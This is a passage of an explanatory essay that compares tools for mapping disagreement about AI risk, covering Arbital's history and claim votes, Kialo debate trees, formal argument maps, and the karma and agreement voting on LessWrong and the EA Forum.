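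Suppose the invented engineer and economist, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and 1%, also vote on the claim "The leading companies would halt after a clear warning sign". The engineer gives it 40% and the economist gives it 95%. Anyone looking at the page can now see a premise on which they differ, and by how much. That premise may be a crux, but two people can differ just as much on a question that has no bearing on their conclusions.

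*How I see knowledge aggregation*, a response to the postmortem, proposes adding conditional claims of the form "if B, then A", with their own votes. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% if the companies would halt and 31% if they would not, and the economist says 0.3% and 15%. If the economist adopted the engineer's 40% chance that the companies would halt and kept his other numbers, his estimate of catastrophe would rise from 1% to about 9% (0.4 × 0.3% plus 0.6 × 15%). If she adopted his 95%, hers would fall from 20% to about 4%. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from whether the companies would halt, which the plain votes could only suggest. Every user would have to cast two extra votes per premise.

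Even plain votes were a problem, because people could not tell what they were voting on. One Arbital claim held that claims are more useful when they are well specified, and a footnote defined "more useful" as at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models. A commenter suggested that a good test of any claim is whether two people with opposing views could both strongly agree with it. Ted Sanders, who had traded on prediction markets for years, voted neutral because he had no idea how to tell 20% more valuable from 40%. Another reader could easily have taken that vote to mean he thought the evidence was balanced. Sanders also commented on a claim that many projects run by effective altruists should disband, rename themselves or aim bigger. He could not tell how many projects counted as "many", or whether to agree if he could imagine both better and worse replacements.

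Claims about AI risk can have the same fault. Two researchers might both assign a 5% probability to "People can always turn off a misbehaving AI", one because she expects the AI to outwit its operators and the other because he expects the operators to be too greedy to turn it off.

Rewording a claim after people had voted on it left the old votes attached to a sentence that no longer existed. In an Arbital discussion about a clarification period, one user warned that freezing every claim at once would produce "a sea of variants". The team planned to allow edits and gray out the earlier votes, but had not yet built this.

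In *Why argument structure is important*, Andrea Gallagher (2017), a user, asked the team to let people define terms, attach evidence for and against a claim, and declare their cruxes. Eric Bruylant, who ran Arbital's community, replied that this seemed optional and that it mattered more to give writers reason to expect readers for good work. Gallagher also argued, in a claim titled *Scalable ways to associate evidence (pro or con) with claims*, that such tools would improve accuracy more than complex voting and reputation systems would. Commenters criticized the claim, and one pointed out that it is sometimes hard to tell whether evidence counts for or against. Gallagher concluded that the comparison had made her point less clear and decided to write a post with several linked claims.

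Arbital's index has at least five claims that Stephanie Zolayvar, one of the developers, drew from a single blog post by Benjamin Hoffman, so a staff member was splitting the post into claims. Several claims by another developer, Eric Rogstad, mention existential risk, for example that the world needs "something like a miracle of good thought" to have decent odds of overcoming it. But these are premises in an argument for having one shared place to talk, and they leave open how dangerous AI is. One of Andreev's favorite results was a page of the blogger Scott Alexander's predictions for 2017, such as that Libya would remain a mess. Forecasts like that suit the format because everyone can see a year later who was right.

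### From startup to shutdown

For most of 2015 Andreev coded alone, while Yudkowsky specified the features. A private version for MIRI opened at the end of the year, but for many months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it. Rogstad and Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and in August the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. At its height Arbital had about a dozen regulars, who wrote a few pages each week, and 50 to 200 readers a day. Most of those readers were redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

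By then the developers felt that relying on Yudkowsky for every design decision was slowing them down. They took over the decisions and soon gave up on building a community around mathematics. In December, Andreev and Bruylant (2016) presented the new plan in *Arbital as single conversational locus*. They argued that LessWrong was in decline and that the same debate now went on in dozens of places, each with only some of the relevant claims. They expected Arbital to eventually become LessWrong's official replacement. Until then, they would admit people a few at a time to protect the quality of discussion. Arbital's announcement of the discussion platform listed the intended norms, including using probabilities, separating out claims and stating cruxes.

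This phase lasted only months. Andreev burned out at the start of 2017 and, after a month away, no longer believed in the plan. Rogstad and Zolayvar still believed in it, and they left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging network for mathematicians, burned out again, and began closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

### Why it failed

Andreev's main explanation is that almost everyone wanted better explanations and better debates, but almost nobody would do the work of producing them. He says this was true of him too. The evidence for this is fairly good, because it happened twice, first with mathematics and then with discussion. Yet plenty of people do write carefully without pay. One person whom the team asked to contribute mathematics in 2016 made only a few small edits, but found answering questions on Math StackExchange almost too addictive. There, somebody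 asks a question and thanks you for the answer. An Arbital page wasn't written for a particular reader, brought little credit, and had to fit into a sequence with other people's pages. This suggests that Arbital offered writers too little reward, and Andreev partly concedes the point. He calls the revival of LessWrong some evidence against his view, and suspects that people are least willing to do the work when their name isn't on it.

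Wikipedia complicates this, because its articles carry no bylines either. A founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter answered in the comments that a dedicated core of volunteers writes most of Wikipedia, and that their community keeps them going by offering feedback, committed collaborators, positions of responsibility, and real power over what the public reads. He had expected every rival he followed to fail, and he saw almost nothing in Arbital's design that would motivate volunteers in this way. Andreev replied that Bruylant had worked on this part-time. Yudkowsky said that he had designed incentives for writers from the start, but that the team ran out of time before building them. This is easy to believe, because the five-part plan put ratings and karma, the only parts that would have rewarded contributors, last, and the team never got past the second part.

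Arbital was also complex. Yudkowsky's description of the project ran to 55 pages. Andreev guessed that an exact specification of what the team had built would take 200 pages, and that the team had built about 15% of the full vision. The team built a question-and-answer system and private subdomains that practically nobody used, and spent months getting the requisites to work across some 30 pages. Several people who had followed the project and read the whole postmortem still asked what Arbital was.

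The last explanation is that nobody tried to recruit an audience. A new site needs readers to attract writers and good pages to attract readers, so it has to bring in one or the other from elsewhere. Andreev thinks he should have persuaded established bloggers to bring their followers. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky could have multiplied the readership by sharing a page a month on Facebook, and guessed that he was holding back until the product was ready. That guess fits Yudkowsky's own comment that he had never predicted that any version the team released would attract many users, and had said so.

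These causes reinforced one another, and the founder's recollection of one failed startup isn't enough to establish which mattered most. It is even weaker evidence about whether claims help people find cruxes, because the team tested them for a few months, with a small invited group and no way to link a premise to a conclusion.

In *Proposal: Hybridizing Forums/Wikis* (2024), the essayist Gwern lists Arbital among the wikis that were set up to let everyone have their own version of a page and ended up deserted. He argues that wikis have so few editors that parallel versions only spread them thinner, and that successful wikis have one consensus text in the hands of a small group. Arbital did have too few writers, but the shortage came before parallel versions could do much harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks shared wikis thrive when their subject comes already divided into parts,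 as a video game does into levels and enemies, and decay when people would divide it differently. Someone worried about AI takeover and someone worried about AI surveillance would probably disagree even about which pages to create.

### The move to LessWrong

By early 2025 nobody could log in to Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. On February 20 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved the public pages to its own site. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), these pages included about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky, mostly on alignment. Lenses, which allow rival versions of a page, still work on LessWrong. So do likes, which show the user's name and determine the order of pages in the site's list of concepts. LessWrong replaced Arbital's claims with a nearly identical prediction tool that it had once offered. Prerequisites and learning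 paths remain on the imported pages, but writers cannot add them to new ones, so new pages lack the feature that might reveal whether a critic knows the background.

The purpose of lenses changed in the move. A reply to a reader's question under the announcement described deciding which edits to accept as the central problem of any wiki. An expert who rewrites a weak page can expect its previous author to fight for the old text. With lenses, the expert leaves the old version alone and writes a new one, which takes first place if readers like it better. This avoids edit wars, but it also removes the pressure on opponents to agree on a sentence. Because many of the site's readers already worry about AI, a skeptic's lens could be excellent and still stay in the second tab. The import also favors existing text because the team set a higher bar for edits to the best Arbital pages, especially those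 in a single author's voice.

Early signs of use are modest. Soon after the launch, a commenter said that much of the score on the concept pages came from himself and Ben Pace, who had gone through them together. The tabs of the imported page about Arbital's aims have scores from 2 to 12, and since a like counts as much as a user's strongest vote, two or three people could account for the highest. One reader who wanted to dispute an imported argument about instrumental goals found that the comment button hid the article and invited suggestions for changing the page. Someone replied, agreeing that this needed fixing.

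People still vote on statements about AI elsewhere, and the wording still causes problems. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), one voter chose the strongest possible "agree" and then explained that this vote understated how bad a future full of suffering would be, but that the word "will" in the statement expressed more certainty than the voter had.

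## Kialo: pro-and-con trees and other argument maps

Kialo, a debate site that opened in August 2017, links each claim to another that it supports or opposes, a link that Arbital's claims lacked. A diagram or linked structure that shows which claims support or attack which others is called an argument map. Kialo's version is a debate tree, in which each claim can have pros and cons beneath it, to any depth. Errikos Pitsos, the founder, has said that Wikipedia "tells you the what and we tell you the why". By July 2023 the company counted more than 18,000 public debates, 720,000 claims and a million votes.

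### How a Kialo debate works

A Kialo debate starts with a thesis, such as "Advanced AI poses an existential risk to humanity". Below it are a column of pros and a column of cons. Each entry should make a single point in fewer than 500 characters, and clicking on an entry opens its own pros and cons. A debate can also start with several theses if the question has more than two answers. *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform* (Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley, 2017) gives the example of a debate about who should win a presidential election, where each candidate has a separate set of pros and cons.

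In a public debate, anyone can vote and suggest claims, but an admin has to approve each suggestion, according to a one-page guide by Kialo. Editors can add, rewrite, move and delete claims, so they can split a suggestion that makes two points or merge one that repeats an earlier point. The software flags likely duplicates. Moderators can link an objection to each place where it applies.

A few people therefore control what everyone else sees. A Kialo staff member, replying to critics in a LessWrong discussion titled *Kialo*, wrote that the company had seen little bias as a result, because "one-sided discussions look really stupid". But a discussion only looks one-sided to somebody who knows what is missing. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and readers like them might not notice if a debate on AI risk left it out.

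Readers rate each claim's impact on the claim directly above it from 0 to 4. In *About Voting*, a help page for Kialo Edu, the classroom version of the site, the company asks voters to consider whether a claim is true and whether it is relevant, which it sums up as "Impact = Veracity + Relevance". Taken literally, this formula would give a certainly true but irrelevant claim half the maximum score. The company also warns that irrelevant claims have little impact, so multiplying veracity by relevance would fit its intention better.

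The site averages the votes and lists the highest-rated claims first. This order is somewhat informative, since in Kialo's policy debates a reader who starts with the most-liked comments will, on average, see more of the winning arguments than one who reads in order of posting. But people can vote on a claim without opening the claims beneath it, and the software doesn't lower a claim's rating when someone posts a strong con under it. Votes are also scarce, at about 1.4 per claim by the company's 2023 totals, while the gauge that shows how many people have voted fills up only at ten. Many ratings must therefore reflect the opinion of one or two people.

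### The checkpoints objection as a tree

The checkpoints objection, that people could step in before a superintelligence killed everyone, might look like this on Kialo:

- Thesis: Advanced AI poses an existential risk to humanity.
  - Con: People will have several chances to step in before a superintelligence could kill everyone.
    - Pro: Nobody has to build one.
      - Con: Companies that are racing each other won't hold back.
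    - Con: It could copy itself to other machines before anyone shut it down.
      - Con: Systems that large run in a few companies' data centers, and those companies can switch them off.
        - Con: Cheaper computation could free it from large data centers.
    - Con: A system that improves itself would leave people no time to step in.
      - Con: Mining materials and building factories takes time, however clever the system is.

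The replies about data centers, cheaper computation and slow factories are adapted from *Artificial intelligence poses an existential risk to humanity*, a public tree of objections on another site.

On Kialo, someone who thinks that data centers solve the problem can find in a few clicks that another person has already made the point, and how others answered it. On a forum, the same exchange might be several pages into a thread about something else. Kialo's format also makes people choose which claim they are attacking. Someone who wanted to add Andrew Ng's quip about overpopulation on Mars would have to file it under a particular claim, perhaps one about how soon superintelligence will arrive, where others could dispute it.

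An argument tree stays readable only if editors keep removing duplicate points. *Artificial intelligence poses an existential risk to humanity* contains at least three versions of the point that AI companies may put profit before safety, as fossil fuel and drug companies did. Two entries compare sharing the code of a human-level AI to publishing the DNA of a deadly virus. A reply to one version leaves the others unanswered.

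### What a tree leaves out

The claim that companies in a race won't hold back appears once in the example, under "Nobody has to build one". It is also relevant to whether people would hand over the resources the system runs on, let it automate the whole economy, or give it access to weapons. If someone adds a claim for each decision, the same premise will appear in four places, and a reader may count it as four separate reasons.

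This can make a large difference. Suppose a reader thinks people have a 50% chance of choosing wrongly at each of the four decisions. If the decisions are independent, the chance of four wrong choices is about 6%. If all four depend only on whether competitors hold back, people will get them all right or all wrong, and the chance is 50%. The tree looks the same in both cases. Linking the copies helps a careful reader notice the overlap, but she still has to work out how much it matters.

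An impact rating isn't a probability either. An average of 2 could mean that everyone voted 2, or that half voted 4 and half voted 0. Kialo's "Perspectives" feature deals with this by showing how supporters and opponents of the thesis voted. It doesn't help with votes on the thesis itself. The invented engineer and economist, whose estimates are 20% and 1%, could both vote 4 because even a 1% chance of catastrophe is an existential risk.

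Readers also can't tell which claim would change a particular person's mind. The economist and the engineer may both fully agree that a superintelligence could copy itself to other machines. Both give that claim a 4, so it goes to the top of the list, but it doesn't affect the economist's conclusion. His crux is whether racing companies would hold back. He gives a low rating to the claim that they won't, which helps push it down the page.

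Two tools partly fix this. Kialo Edu's *Guided Voting* describes a mode that takes users through the claims they haven't voted on and flags votes that seem to clash, such as high ratings for both a claim and a con beneath it. The prompt is useful, although the two votes can be consistent if the voter thinks the pros outweigh the con. *AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive guide based on interviews with AI researchers, has five chapters of short linked articles on the arguments the researchers raised most often. It asks readers whether they agree and directs them to the material most relevant to them. This suits one reader with one objection, but it doesn't show two people where they disagree.

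### Maps with more structure

The research group AI Impacts keeps a wiki of arguments for and against existential risk from AI. Its page *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, last edited in July 2024, sorts the arguments by scenario: AI systems with bad goals take control, AI empowers malicious people, someone uses it in error, or it intensifies destructive competition. Some arguments have an "apparent status", the editors' own assessment. For example, one argument holds that humans dominate other species because they are smarter, so a smarter "species" would dominate humans. The editors call it somewhat suggestive but not valid, since intelligence doesn't generally correlate with dominance among animals.

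The wiki also argues, in a point that bears on the checkpoints, that events could move too fast for people to review them, prepare for them or take part. The editors find this suggestive too, but note that the burden of proof should arguably be high for something as implausible as the destruction of humanity, and that the argument would justify worry about many other technologies.

They also warn readers that the arguments may be different ways of looking at one situation rather than independent lines of evidence. A debate tree that repeats a premise needs the same warning. But the assessments come from one group, and a skeptic who disagrees with a status can't vote it down.

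A later version from AI Impacts, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, pairs each argument with selected counterarguments and a poll. A reader who commented on the group's blog found it useful but complained that it didn't separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". The reader had voted on whether the risk was likely, and often voted no. Someone with the same views who voted on whether it was possible could have voted yes.

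*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* is an argument map that uses the Argument Interchange Format, a standard for storing arguments as data. The format records the step from premises to conclusion as a separate item, so someone can accept every premise and still object to the step. The map uses this to represent a paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who dispute the validity of Bostrom's case for existential risk. They distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal well. If one premise is about general intelligence and another is about instrumental intelligence, both can be true without the conclusion following.

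Kialo has no good place for this objection. One user in the LessWrong discussion of the site described the same difficulty in general terms. A claim C may support claim B in some cases, but not in the case that matters for claim A, further up the tree. The user could find no way to express this except by giving C a low rating or leaving a comment that few people would read.

The formal map also allows a program to work out which claims survive all the attacks on them. The program looks for sets of claims that don't attack one another and can answer every attack from outside. The mapmaker applied this to the philosopher David Chalmers' amplification premise, which holds that a machine somewhat smarter than people would lead to one that is vastly smarter:

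1. The map starts with the premise and the objections to it attacking each other. The program finds two possible sets, one with the premise and one with the objections.
2. The mapmaker adds Chalmers' replies to the objections. Against the objection that progress will slow down, for instance, Chalmers holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Now only the set with the premise survives.
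3. The mapmaker adds the "complexity brake", the idea that intelligence gets harder to understand the further research goes, as an attack on that reply. The premise falls.
4. Chalmers could answer that the reply already deals with the complexity brake. The two then attack each other, and there are two possible sets again.

Each new entry changed the result, although nobody had learned anything about how hard it is to improve intelligence. The program checks which entries answer which and ignores how strong the answers are. The mapmaker accepts this and treats such a map as a display of possible alternatives, not a way to reach a definite conclusion.

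The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project starts from causes and aims to link the debate's cruxes in a single model. Its members have used this dispute as an example. Comparisons with the brain suggest that computers are already powerful enough to run a human-level AI. But training an AI may be more like evolving a brain than running one, and the computing power for that may be 30 years away. Engineers might need less of it because they can optimize directly for what they want, which evolution could not. However, they can't say exactly what they want, though they got computers to recognize images despite the same problem.

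On Kialo, these would be nested pros and cons, and readers would rate each one. The project's members care more about what each argument implies for the date when human-level AI arrives. They have worked with Analytica, a program for building quantitative models. A user can enter an argument as an effect with a range, for example that it makes progress 50% faster, give or take 5%, and the program can then simulate many possible outcomes. In a finished model, the economist could replace his answers with the engineer's one at a time, and the one that changed his estimate of the risk of catastrophe most would be his crux.

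Such a model takes far more work to build than a tree, and somebody has to supply every number. It also requires both sides to accept the same boxes and arrows. One of the project's members conceded that Analytica doesn't really represent conflicting models. A critic who thinks "superintelligence" is a confused idea can't express this by entering a low probability that it arrives by 2040.

People are still starting new maps. *Research reality graphing to support AI policy and more* proposes a detailed graph of AI policy research that policymakers could browse by starting from a single question and working down. *Arguments Map*, a 2026 project, is meant to let anyone find out where they stand on AI risk and what follows from it. Its creator considers it "utterly ridiculous" not to see AI as a threat, so skeptics will want to check which of their arguments the map includes.

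### Experiments on argument maps

The best field evidence comes from the Deliberatorium, a website where people map proposals and the arguments for and against them. Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it. An account on the website Management Innovation eXchange describes a first large trial with 220 master's students at the University of Naples, and an exercise that condensed a web forum on carbon offsetting into a single map.

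A later trial compared the map directly with a forum. Klein, Spada and Calabretta report in *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* that more than 400 members of Italy's Democratic Party took part, debating how to reform the electoral law. Participedia, a website that documents experiments in public participation, mentions ten moderators, or about one for every 40 participants. A site like Kialo would struggle to find enough volunteers to match that ratio.

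Klein and colleagues expected the map's structure to cut repetition drastically and encourage clarity. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, an early workshop paper by Spada, Klein and colleagues, found that the map and the forum produced different levels of argumentation, but that participants were about equally active and equally likely to stay. A fuller comparison of usability, activity and the quality of collaboration, which Klein, Spada and Paulson describe in a case study, was less favorable to the map. The forum produced more activity and more ideas, and its users thought better of the collaboration.

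Part of this gap may be intentional, since a point that five people post on a forum should appear only once on a map. But forum users also produced more ideas, and a tool that people enjoy less will have trouble attracting volunteers.

Maps seem to do better on civility. Klein and Majdoubi, in *The medium is the message*, found 50% fewer highly toxic posts in a structured deliberation than in an unstructured one. They think people in an ordinary thread use extreme language to get attention, and that a shared, organized set of arguments removes this incentive. The explanation is plausible, though toxicity is hard to measure. Google's widely used scoring tool gives a sarcastic comment about a "quote unquote expert" only 4 points out of 100, but 76 to a comment that sympathizes with someone who was called a big fat jerk.

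Chaudoin and colleagues propose experiments that others could run on Kialo but report no results of their own. They describe one classroom example, in which 15 doctoral students, divided into pro and con teams, wrote 122 claims in a week. The students had a seminar to prepare for, so the example is weak evidence about volunteers. Two of the proposed experiments would be useful for studying disagreement about AI risk. In one, people would fill in a tree for both sides, which would show how well skeptics and worriers know each other's arguments. In the other, each person would build a map and mark the arguments that matter most to them, which would come close to collecting cruxes. Neither the trial in the Democratic Party nor the one in Naples concerned a question like AI risk, where the parties disagree mainly about forecasts.

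Language models could do much of the work of filling in and tidying a tree. Researchers have already trained models on Kialo's debates to write arguments and judge the quality of claims. On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, one commenter on the question *Why is argument mapping not more common in EA/rationality* expected chatbots to make maps less useful, because anyone can ask a chatbot for arguments and counterarguments suited to them. But chatbots answer each person privately, so two people who disagree would get different lists, while a shared tree at least shows both the same objections.

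### An index to the debate

The harshest critic in the LessWrong discussion of Kialo wrote of such sites that "People keep rebuilding this thing" and called it a mistake. The critic argued that labeling everything as for or against suits questions that are a matter of weighing considerations, but that few questions worth discussing are like that. In the critic's view, the most valuable contributions clarify a question, approach it from a new direction or show that it doesn't matter. Kialo's staff replied that debates can have several theses and that users can comment on claims.

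The debate about AI risk illustrates the critic's point. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish between building a superintelligence and the later checkpoints, and this distinction is neither a pro nor a con. Editors could put it into the tree by splitting the objection into two claims, but readers would then see the new arrangement without the reason for it.

A similar objection came up when a committee for the programming language Haskell tried Kialo in December 2020. If eight members liked a proposal and three disliked it for different reasons, the page would contain three cons and no pros, misrepresenting the committee's opinion. Breitner (2020) answered that Kialo is "not a voting tool" but a way to map out the arguments. On this view, a tree is an index to a debate, which has to put each argument where people will look for it but can leave the weighing to them.

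This answers much of the criticism, but Kialo doesn't present its trees only as indexes. It can show an impact meter on every claim and sort claims by rating, so readers get something like a verdict even if they don't want one. An index should also be complete, but one commenter on the EA Forum found an overwhelming number of objections in some parts of Kialo and missing arguments in others. The commenter also found little useful information in the votes and called the site a "terribly unreliable resource" for understanding an argument. The same commenter suspected that maps are most helpful to beginners, who care least about the details, and that people who build maps get little credit and few readers.

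Another commenter there preferred double crux to ordinary argument mapping, but doubted that more of either would bring much clarity to AI safety. The commenter thought the limit was how much of their reasoning people can make explicit. That is probably true of a researcher's sense that a training method will go wrong, but less true of the claim that racing companies won't hold back. That claim takes one sentence to state, though a debate tree can still bury it three levels down.

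## LessWrong and the EA Forum: separate votes for quality and agreement

LessWrong and the EA Forum host much of the detailed argument about AI risk that Wikipedia's sourcing rules exclude. The arguments are not grouped by the claims they dispute. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes determine how prominently each one appears. Until 2022, readers had a single vote to express any opinion of a comment. They now have two, one for whether it deserves attention and one for whether they agree with it.

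### How votes become visibility

Karma is the score a post or comment gets from readers' up and down votes, and authors collect karma from everything they write. Votes from users with more karma count for more. On LessWrong, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 from someone with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000, according to a table by jimrandomh, one of the site's developers. The EA Forum adopted this system from LessWrong, with similar weights.

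The front page ranks posts by score and age, so a new post with a few votes can appear above an older one with many, then move down as it ages. One EA Forum author complained that a post based on five months of work had left the front page in less than a day. Comments appear with the highest score first, and the software collapses those with very low scores.

This kind of ranking favors posts that mildly interest everyone over posts that strongly interest a few people. The EA Forum's staff reached the same conclusion and proposed moving posts about the movement's own affairs out of the main list, because those posts were crowding out specialist work. The ranking puts a technical objection to one step of the argument about AI takeover at the same disadvantage.

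Low karma also limits how much a person can write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives the rules as of January 2025. Users with less than 5 karma can write three comments a day and two posts a week, and users below zero can write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. The harshest limit, one comment a week, applies to users with negative karma whose recent contributions have a combined score of −30 or worse and at least five different downvoters. Newcomers who write about AI face "particularly high standards", and the moderators advise those who get downvotes to ask questions in an open thread instead.

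The requirement of several downvoters is meant to keep one angry opponent from silencing someone. The moderator who designed it concedes that it doesn't work well, because anyone who comments a lot will already have a few downvoters, and a single strong vote can then push them over the limit. One user cynically concluded that people who have hit a limit should write comments nobody will bother to vote on, so that their bad scores drop out of the recent window sooner.

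### What a single score hides

Suppose the invented economist joins LessWrong and writes that AI companies would stop long before they built anything dangerous. Ten fairly new readers find the comment useful and give it one point each. Two readers with 25,000 karma each think it is wrong and strong-downvote it, taking off 20 points in total. Not counting the economist's automatic vote for himself, the comment ends at −10 and drops to the bottom of the thread, although ten of the twelve voters liked it. Readers can't tell from its score whether it was badly argued or merely unpopular.

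The two downvoters may have been fair. LessWrong has always asked people to vote for what they want to see more of, but one user said that in practice his vote was a product of how glad he was that somebody had written the comment and how much he agreed with it. A reader who thinks a comment is well argued but false has no good way to vote under that system.

Weighted votes make the problem worse if people with high karma tend to share an outlook. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that weighted votes let a small number of users decide which threads others see. Henry Howard's *Poll* (2025) describes a loop in which people with popular views earn karma, gain voting power from it, and use that power to reward each other. Defenders of weighted votes say that people with a lot of karma know the subject better and are less likely to be trolls. One user adds that without weights, whoever shows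 up when a thread gets popular would dominate the vote, as on Reddit. Both arguments seem right, so on a forum where most established users worry about AI, weighted votes would both give knowledgeable people more influence and reinforce the view they already share.

People disagree about whether skeptics of AI risk fare badly on these sites, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The moderator behind the rate limits says that good dissenting posts usually get a lot of upvotes. For a long time the most upvoted post on LessWrong was Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. A post that offered a bet against people who expected advanced AI soon had more than three times the karma of anything else published that day. But an EA Forum contributor who thinks human-level AI is a long way off reports getting downvotes for giving standard definitions of machine-learning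 terms, and for pointing out an error that a study's researchers later corrected. The same contributor says that in about five long exchanges, three opponents changed their minds significantly.

These accounts are compatible. The moderator also says that weak comments usually get a few upvotes if they agree with the consensus and a few downvotes if they don't. So although excellent skeptical comments do well, most comments on any forum are mediocre, and a skeptic's mediocre comment scores lower than an equally mediocre one from someone worried about AI risk.

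### The second vote

LessWrong first tried a more elaborate system. In January 2022, jimrandomh (2022), in *Open Thread*, let readers rate each comment as true or false, hitting the mark or missing the point, clear or muddled, and seeking truth or seeking conflict. They could also add emoji for skepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. The hope was that people would learn from the ballot what makes a good comment, even if they rarely voted. Many users found it overwhelming, and some pointed out that the four ratings would mostly rise and fall together. One user thought it could help newcomers, who learn little because their comments often get no votes.

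The version that LessWrong kept has two scales. After trying it on more than 15 threads, the site turned it on for all new comment threads in June 2022, and the EA Forum followed that September. Readers still use the karma vote to show whether they want to see more of this sort of thing. They use the agreement vote to show whether they agree with what the comment says, and this vote doesn't affect the comment's karma, its author's karma or its place in the thread. Both votes can be normal or strong.

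During the launch discussion, one critic of the feature asked what it meant that a comment of his had +8 karma and −9 agreement. The obvious reading is that people were glad to have the comment in the thread but mostly thought it was wrong. With a single vote, the two reactions would have partly canceled out and left a score near zero, which looks the same as indifference.

It is harder to tell from the scores how many people held each view. The +8 could come from eight new users or from a single strong vote by somebody with 5,000 karma, and one strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma is enough for −9. Another user found a comment with −10 agreement from one voter. Readers can hover over each score to see how many people voted, but a net −9 could still mean 10 votes disagreeing and 1 agreeing, or 49 disagreeing and 40 agreeing. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong,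 shows the ratio of agreement to disagreement, which distinguishes a lopsided vote like the first from a nearly even one like the second.

### Objections at launch

The sharpest critic was Sabien, who had published the essay on double crux. He wanted the second vote to be about whether a comment was true, and expected "agree" and "disagree" to measure how much the author resembled the other readers. He thought that long records of negative scores would constantly remind some people that they didn't belong, and that they might leave. Other users replied that they already read "agree" as "true, as far as I can tell". One of them compared the agreement vote to a quick, coarse version of Arbital's probability votes. Another said that a disagree vote felt bad on a comment that people had also downvoted, but good on one they had upvoted.

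The label on the second button matters less than Sabien thought when nobody can check the answer. Even if it said "true", LessWrong users would have only their own forecasts for judging a comment that put the risk of extinction at 1%. His worry about belonging is more serious because it doesn't depend on the label. A skeptic whose comments regularly get −15 for agreement may well stop writing, whatever karma the comments get.

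Another objection was that comments often make several claims. A reader might agree with a comment that companies are racing, doubt its claim that they will build a superintelligence by 2030 and reject the law that the same comment proposes. One user tried posting a comment and then listing its claims as separate replies, so people could vote on each. On the EA Forum, somebody suggested letting authors name the claim that the vote is about. Someone replying to a similar proposal gave the example of Yudkowsky's long 2022 post on why advanced AI would probably kill everyone. If he had chosen "there is at least a 50% chance of extinction" as the claim, many people would have agreed, and they would have seemed to support the post's much longer and stronger list of claims.

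Some users feared that people would click the disagree button instead of writing a rebuttal. Without the button, a person who objected to a comment had a reason to work out why and write it down. This is plausible, but people could already object without explanation by downvoting, which reduced the author's karma and the comment's visibility. Nobody seems to have tested whether the new button mainly replaced replies or downvotes. An agreement score of −9 is of little use to the economist, because he can't tell from it which of his premises readers reject.

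Others predicted that the two scores would move together, and one offered to bet on it. An EA Forum user who objected to the feature said he couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something and still wanting others to see it. Several people upvoted his comment while marking that they disagreed with it.

### Do the two scores differ?

At the end of 2022, an EA Forum user plotted karma against agreement for the forum's comments and found a strong relationship. The predictions were therefore right about the general pattern, but it has at least three possible explanations. Readers may overrate comments they agree with. True comments may be both more useful and easier to agree with. Or a comment with 500 readers may simply collect more votes of both kinds than one with 20. This last effect would produce a correlation even if every reader kept the two judgments completely separate, so the plot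 can't show that the second vote failed.

A better test would compare comments in the same thread with about the same number of voters. *lesswrong 260509*, a public collection of LessWrong posts and comments meant for research on voting patterns, among other things, could be a starting point. Researchers could also use it to check whether comments that doubt AI doom get high karma and low agreement, as the designers intended, or low scores on both.

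The same EA Forum analysis found that nearly all the comments with the most agreement defended the movement's leaders or their decisions against criticism. None was about how to do good effectively. High agreement there seems to have been partly a show of solidarity, which supports Sabien's reading of the button.

The exceptions to the correlation are the most useful part of the system. Nearly identical requests appeared on both forums for a way to find comments with high karma and strong disagreement. The reasoning was that such comments must have earned their upvotes for something other than expressing popular opinions, so they would be a good source of arguments new to the reader. For someone trying to understand why others don't share their view of AI risk, this list would be more useful than one sorted by either score alone.

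LessWrong and the EA Forum added agreement votes only to comments. A long skeptical essay published as a post still got a single score for both quality and agreement, and users of both sites have asked for agreement votes on posts. The gap is significant because the front page consists of posts.

### Early votes and later ones

Voters can see the current score before they vote, and this may influence them. The best evidence comes from an experiment on a different site, a news site where users vote on comments, which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in *Science* in 2013. Over five months, they randomly gave about 100,000 new comments an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote, or no vote. The artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote and raised the final score by 25% on average. After an artificial downvote, other users corrected the score. Herding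 occurred in politics but not in every topic.

It's uncertain how well this carries over to LessWrong. One point was enough to start the effect in the experiment, and an early strong vote from a veteran LessWrong user can be worth ten. But users there may also be more inclined to correct a score they think is wrong. On the EA Forum, a staff member said he votes on whether a contribution seems overrated or underrated, so he might downvote a short post with more than 60 karma but leave the same post alone at 1. Another user admitted to following the crowd. A 2012 observation that top articles often had "upvoted" near the start of their first comment prompted an amateur experiment on LessWrong, which was inconclusive.

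Indirect evidence also comes from one of LessWrong's reviews, where users vote on older posts with the benefit of hindsight. The correlation between a post's karma and its review vote total was 0.36, or 0.43 without one unusual post. Early luck could therefore have a large effect on karma, though readers can also change their minds for good reasons.

The order of comments matters separately from their scores. On one large subreddit, the top comment appeared on average about four and a half minutes after the post. The moderators then turned on Reddit's "contest mode" for the first hour of each post, which shuffles comments and hides their scores. After that, the top comment came after about eleven minutes and was nearly twice as long. In an argument about AI risk, where a careful reply takes an hour to write, ranking by score from the first minute probably favors people who have an opinion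 ready.

### Reactions to a single sentence

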